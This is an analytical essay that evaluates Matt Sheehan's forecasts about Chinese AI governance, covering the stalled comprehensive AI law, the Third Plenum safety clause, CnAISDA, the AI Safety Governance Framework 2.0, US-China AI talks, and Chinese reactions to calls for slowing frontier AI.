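The explanation is plausible, but it fits the sequence of plans only loosely. Singer and Sheehan date the push for development to late 2022, yet the State Council put the bill on its plan about six months later and kept it there in 2024. It removed the bill only in May 2025, several months after DeepSeek had restored official confidence. Under their theory, that confidence should have made tighter control more likely. The weak economy might explain the removal, or the drafters may have failed to agree.

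Zhi gave Legal Daily a different reason, describing the wait as a deliberate strategy in which China makes rules for particular fields first and will write a unified law when conditions are ripe. In Zhi's account, narrow rules can deal with a problem quickly and suit industries that use AI in very different ways, while a law covering everything may contain little more than general principles. The eventual drafters can also learn from court cases and local experiments.

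Sheehan made a similar point in 2023, when he described the targeted rules as groundwork for the law. But those rules can also become a substitute for it. Each new rule on chatbots, labels or AI companions gives officials more experience, but it also removes one of the problems that a comprehensive law was supposed to solve. Zhi's conditions also don't set a clear point at which to stop waiting, because they include understanding how AI develops and how industry uses it, and both keep changing.

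Zhi's strategy may be partly a rationalization after the fact. If the plan had always been to wait, the State Council would have had little reason in 2023 to announce preparations for a draft.

### Scoring the timing and the direction

Sheehan's timing was wrong. No official draft appeared by the end of 2024, and no law had been completed by June 2026, the latest date his forecast implied. His hedges make the error less serious, but readers would reasonably have taken the dates as his best guess.

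In January 2024, reporters at MIT Technology Review made a similar but more cautious forecast. They thought a first draft of the law might appear that year but could take longer, and they expected internet regulators to keep issuing narrower rules in the meantime. Their forecast was closer to what happened than Sheehan's, though they had six more months of evidence.

An even simpler forecast would have been more accurate than both. It would have ignored the State Council's announcement and assumed that ministries would keep issuing narrow rules, which has been right every year so far. Sheehan also predicted those rules, and that was the more reliable part of his forecast. His mistake was to assume that an early entry in a legislative plan meant a law would follow on a set schedule.

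It is too early to say whether Sheehan was right about the direction. His forecast says only "in the years ahead", and without a deadline it could never be proved wrong. March 2028 is a reasonable deadline because the current legislature's five-year term ends then and Sheehan's paper will be nearly five years old. For a law to pass by then on the usual timetable, the NPCSC would have to take up a bill by about the spring of 2027. The official statements of 2026 make a law more likely than it looked in May 2025.

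Whether Sheehan's forecast proves right will depend on the law's content as well as its date. He expected a capstone that built on the existing rules and was comparable in scale to the European Union's AI Act. Officials now often present the law as a way to encourage the industry. In Global Times' *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026), for example, the deputy justice minister, Wu Zeng, listed it among measures to promote scientific and technological innovation. Zhi wants lawmakers to move algorithm filing and safety assessments from ministry rules into higher-level legislation. A law that did this across the main uses of AI would match Sheehan's forecast, but one that mostly promised research funding and computing power would not.

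## Forecasts about AI safety, drawn from party documents and expert statements

The party documents and speeches that Sheehan used in his work on AI safety rarely mention an agency, a deadline or even a particular danger. He drew more tentative conclusions from them than from legislative plans, which at least identify a bill. Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that concern about catastrophic risks had taken hold among elite Chinese scientists from about 2020 and was reaching the party leadership by mid-2024.

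One of the early warnings came from Wen Gao, who directed a major AI lab and was then the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on AI that could improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. Gao and the other authors expected catastrophe unless someone developed countermeasures.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, went further in public. In October 2023, he and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In a speech at a 2024 conference in Shanghai, quoted by Singer and colleagues, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and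 said humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. At the same conference, Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility.

Sheehan thought such opinions had more influence in Beijing than in Washington, because academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and business leaders play a smaller part in policy debates. He also traced one phrase from an advisory committee to Xi. In September 2021 the committee, which advised the science ministry and had Xue as its chair, called for AI to remain "always under human control". In October 2023 Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, used almost the same words. This is good evidence that the wording reached party leaders, but weaker evidence that the scientists' fears did, since the leaders had long wanted AI to be "controllable" and seem to have meant control by the Chinese state.

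A few weeks after Xi's initiative, a vice minister attended the British government's AI Safety Summit, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sheehan did not treat the signature as proof of concern about such harm. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international governance, so they had reason to sign whatever they thought of the risks.

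### The Third Plenum and the word *anquan*

Sheehan put more weight on a single clause from the party's Third Plenum in July 2024, which called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Third Plenum is a meeting held about once every five years to set economic and social policy.

The Chinese word in that clause is *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. In a document about AI, it might refer to systems that escape human control, to hackers, or to politically sensitive content. China's early AI rules required *anquan* assessments, which were mainly about what the software showed people. A sceptic could therefore read the clause as a request for more censorship.

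Sheehan interpreted the clause by its place in the plenum document. It appears in a subsection on public security, alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. The document covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan was confident that the clause was not about content, and said more cautiously that it appeared to concern large-scale threats to the public.

That argument rules out censorship fairly well but leaves several other meanings possible. The clause follows one on cybersecurity. The party's official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", none of which is a typical worry about frontier AI. Sheehan found a closer match in a People's Daily article that called for research on "frontier safety technology". But Singer and colleagues say a senior official in Jiangsu Province wrote it, so it may be weak evidence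 of what the central leadership meant.

Later evidence supported Sheehan's reading of the clause. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. According to Singer and colleagues, the official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, which are tools of disaster management.

### CnAISDA

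Sheehan told readers that safety institutions were the sign to watch. He noted that regulators could require developers to check for certain risks using tests from existing Chinese labs. He thought a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be an even stronger signal. His only forecast was that China was "unlikely to simply copy-paste" the foreign models, because several agencies were competing for leadership.

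That forecast came true within six months. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research institutes under the industry ministry. The table compares it with the British institute as of June 2025, when Singer and colleagues published their study.

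| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of existing institutions |
| Main work | Testing frontier models, research and international contacts | Representing China abroad and advising the government |
| Testing of its own | Yes | None apparent, though some members test models |
| Resources | £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff | No apparent staff or budget of its own |

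The American institute also tested models, and kept many of its functions when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. CnAISDA shares both institutes' stated concern with catastrophic risks, but had no apparent role in supervising Chinese developers. Its website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

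Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, though they also thought that experts behind it, such as Yao and Xue, were genuinely worried. The first conclusion matters more for Sheehan's argument. He had considered a safety institute a meaningful signal because the foreign ones tested models. CnAISDA launched without that function, so it is stronger evidence of China's diplomatic ambitions than of a plan to check its own companies.

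The authors expected CnAISDA to have an effect by giving its members more influence in China, which is difficult to observe from outside. It has not been prominent in the most important diplomacy since. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short announcement of a US–China dialogue on AI, does not mention it, and neither does Sheehan's July 2026 article on what that dialogue should cover.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

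In September 2025, a year after the first version, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which pairs nearly thirty risks with possible countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer identified three main additions.

- The drafters gave much more attention to open models, which anyone can download and modify. They warned that a flaw in one could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones.
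- They wrote that AI would sharply reduce demand for traditional labour. The first version had mentioned employment only briefly and vaguely.
- They went into more detail on catastrophic risks, including terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and people losing control of advanced systems.

The drafters suggested using "circuit breakers" in extreme situations to guard against loss of control, and leaving sensitive material out of training data to guard against weapons misuse. But they proposed little more than better assessment to address flaws in open models.

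The labour warning was part of a wider concern about jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (2026), Sheehan wrote that fears of displacement had risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as he could tell, senior officials. He added that the party was also worried about the public's fears. So a document that shows growing Chinese concern about AI does not necessarily show that the concern is mainly about catastrophe.

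Sheehan and Singer considered whether the framework was diplomacy, and judged that it was aimed mainly at a domestic audience. Its drafters had published an official English translation and described the first version as a way to implement Xi's global initiative, which suggested a foreign audience. But they released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, where China promoted a vaguer plan for spreading AI. Sheehan and Singer also pointed out that within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a list of standards to implement it, and had since completed some on labelling AI-generated content.

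The timing of the release supports the forecasts better than the labelling standards do. China had required labels on some synthetic media since 2019, so the newer standards would probably have come anyway.

Sheehan and Singer predicted that China was "likely" to turn the framework into binding technical standards and regulatory tools "much faster" than the United States would do the same with the risk management framework of its standards agency, NIST. NIST had released that guidance in January 2023, and it was still non-binding when they wrote. Ten days after releasing its framework, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and its scale.

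This forecast's clearest success is the companion chatbot rule, which the CAC issued seven months after the framework came out. The CAC may have had the rule in mind already, but China did move quickly from identifying a risk to regulating it.

Catastrophic risks are a harder test of the forecast. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) described a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing of models. Beyond information control, he listed its uses as labelling, companion chatbots and "emerging safeguards" on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agent safeguards come closest to addressing loss of control. His list includes no duty to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could evade its operators. Such a duty would be the best answer to the sceptics, because it would impose costs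 on Chinese companies and bring Beijing little diplomatic benefit. The forecast has been borne out for everyday harms, but the companion rule is almost no evidence of how fast China will regulate extreme ones.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In August 2024 Sheehan called binding international agreements on frontier AI "a long shot" because China and the United States distrusted each other and each would feel pressure to build the most powerful systems first. He thought narrow technical contact on testing and reducing risks might still be possible. He cited the Cold War, when the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, but said nobody had yet invented an equivalent for AI.

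After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Xinhua said the next round of talks would be in November. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that basic details of the reporting channel were still not public, including who would staff it and what would happen after an alert.

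The presidents met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But there was little sign of a wider agreement. Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

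These announcements don't commit either country to limit or test its frontier models, so Sheehan's "long shot" forecast is still correct, although he set no date. He was also right that some contact was possible, but it is less certain that the contact will be technical. An alert channel is for managing crises, and both sides can use one without revealing how they test models. The plan to compare testing methods is much closer to what he described, but it is weaker evidence than actual sharing would be.

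Sheehan was still pessimistic about treaties in his July 2026 article, written between the Beijing and Washington summits. He wrote that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible yet, and instead proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Talks would help both countries do this better and give each some idea of the other's precautions. He argued that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to have a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. But he warned against trading safety promises for looser chip export controls, and said that Washington should walk away if that was all Beijing wanted.

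Sheehan's view of what cooperation requires had changed somewhat. In 2024 he called mutual recognition of a common threat a prerequisite for technical engagement. By 2026 he put more weight on national self-interest and said that trust was unnecessary. He also expected more from China. In his Cold War example, technology flowed only from the stronger side to the weaker. But in 2026 he thought that future advances in safety might come from Chinese researchers and that the United States could learn from how China registers and tests models.

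### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. Observers saw this as a deliberate attempt to create a parallel, China-led track, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026). The NPCSC ratified the founding agreement in November.

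That agreement is a treaty about AI, but it would count against Sheehan's "long shot" only on a literal reading. He based that forecast on rivalry between the two countries that build the most advanced systems, and a treaty that leaves out one of them does not restrain that rivalry. Setting up an organization is also different from agreeing on limits for frontier models.

The organization has more bearing on Sheehan's 2023 claim, which played down the desire for global leadership as a driver of China's AI rules. China plainly wants such leadership now, but Sheehan was explaining rules that already existed. The histories of those rules involve a news app, face-swapping and ChatGPT, and show little sign of foreign policy. China released the 2025 framework at home while its diplomats took a different plan to the United Nations, which suggests that domestic regulation and diplomacy remained largely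 separate. The claim would look weaker for future rules if China began writing domestic requirements to match standards it had first negotiated inside the new organization.

### Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown

The sceptics gained new evidence in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He also wanted tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation" of American models, which means training a model on another model's output. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Beijing might have responded more warmly if it cared about catastrophic risks.

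In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang replied that officials had attacked what Amodei said about China and had barely discussed the slowdown itself. They described the mood among Chinese technology and policy experts as scepticism rather than rejection. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others the feasibility of a slowdown. In conversations, some influential members of the policy community said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response.

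Some evidence supports Sheehan and Zhuang's view that Amodei's remarks on China provoked the attacks. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require slower development, and Chinese officials did not comment. Officials may, however, have paid less attention to those statements. Amodei's proposals would also have hurt Chinese companies, so Beijing had a reason to object even if he had put them politely.

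The private conversations are the most interesting evidence and the hardest to check. Chinese experts who discuss frontier risks with American researchers may well be more worried than their colleagues. Sheehan's 2024 argument also began with a small group of scientists who were unusually well connected abroad, so it had the same problem.
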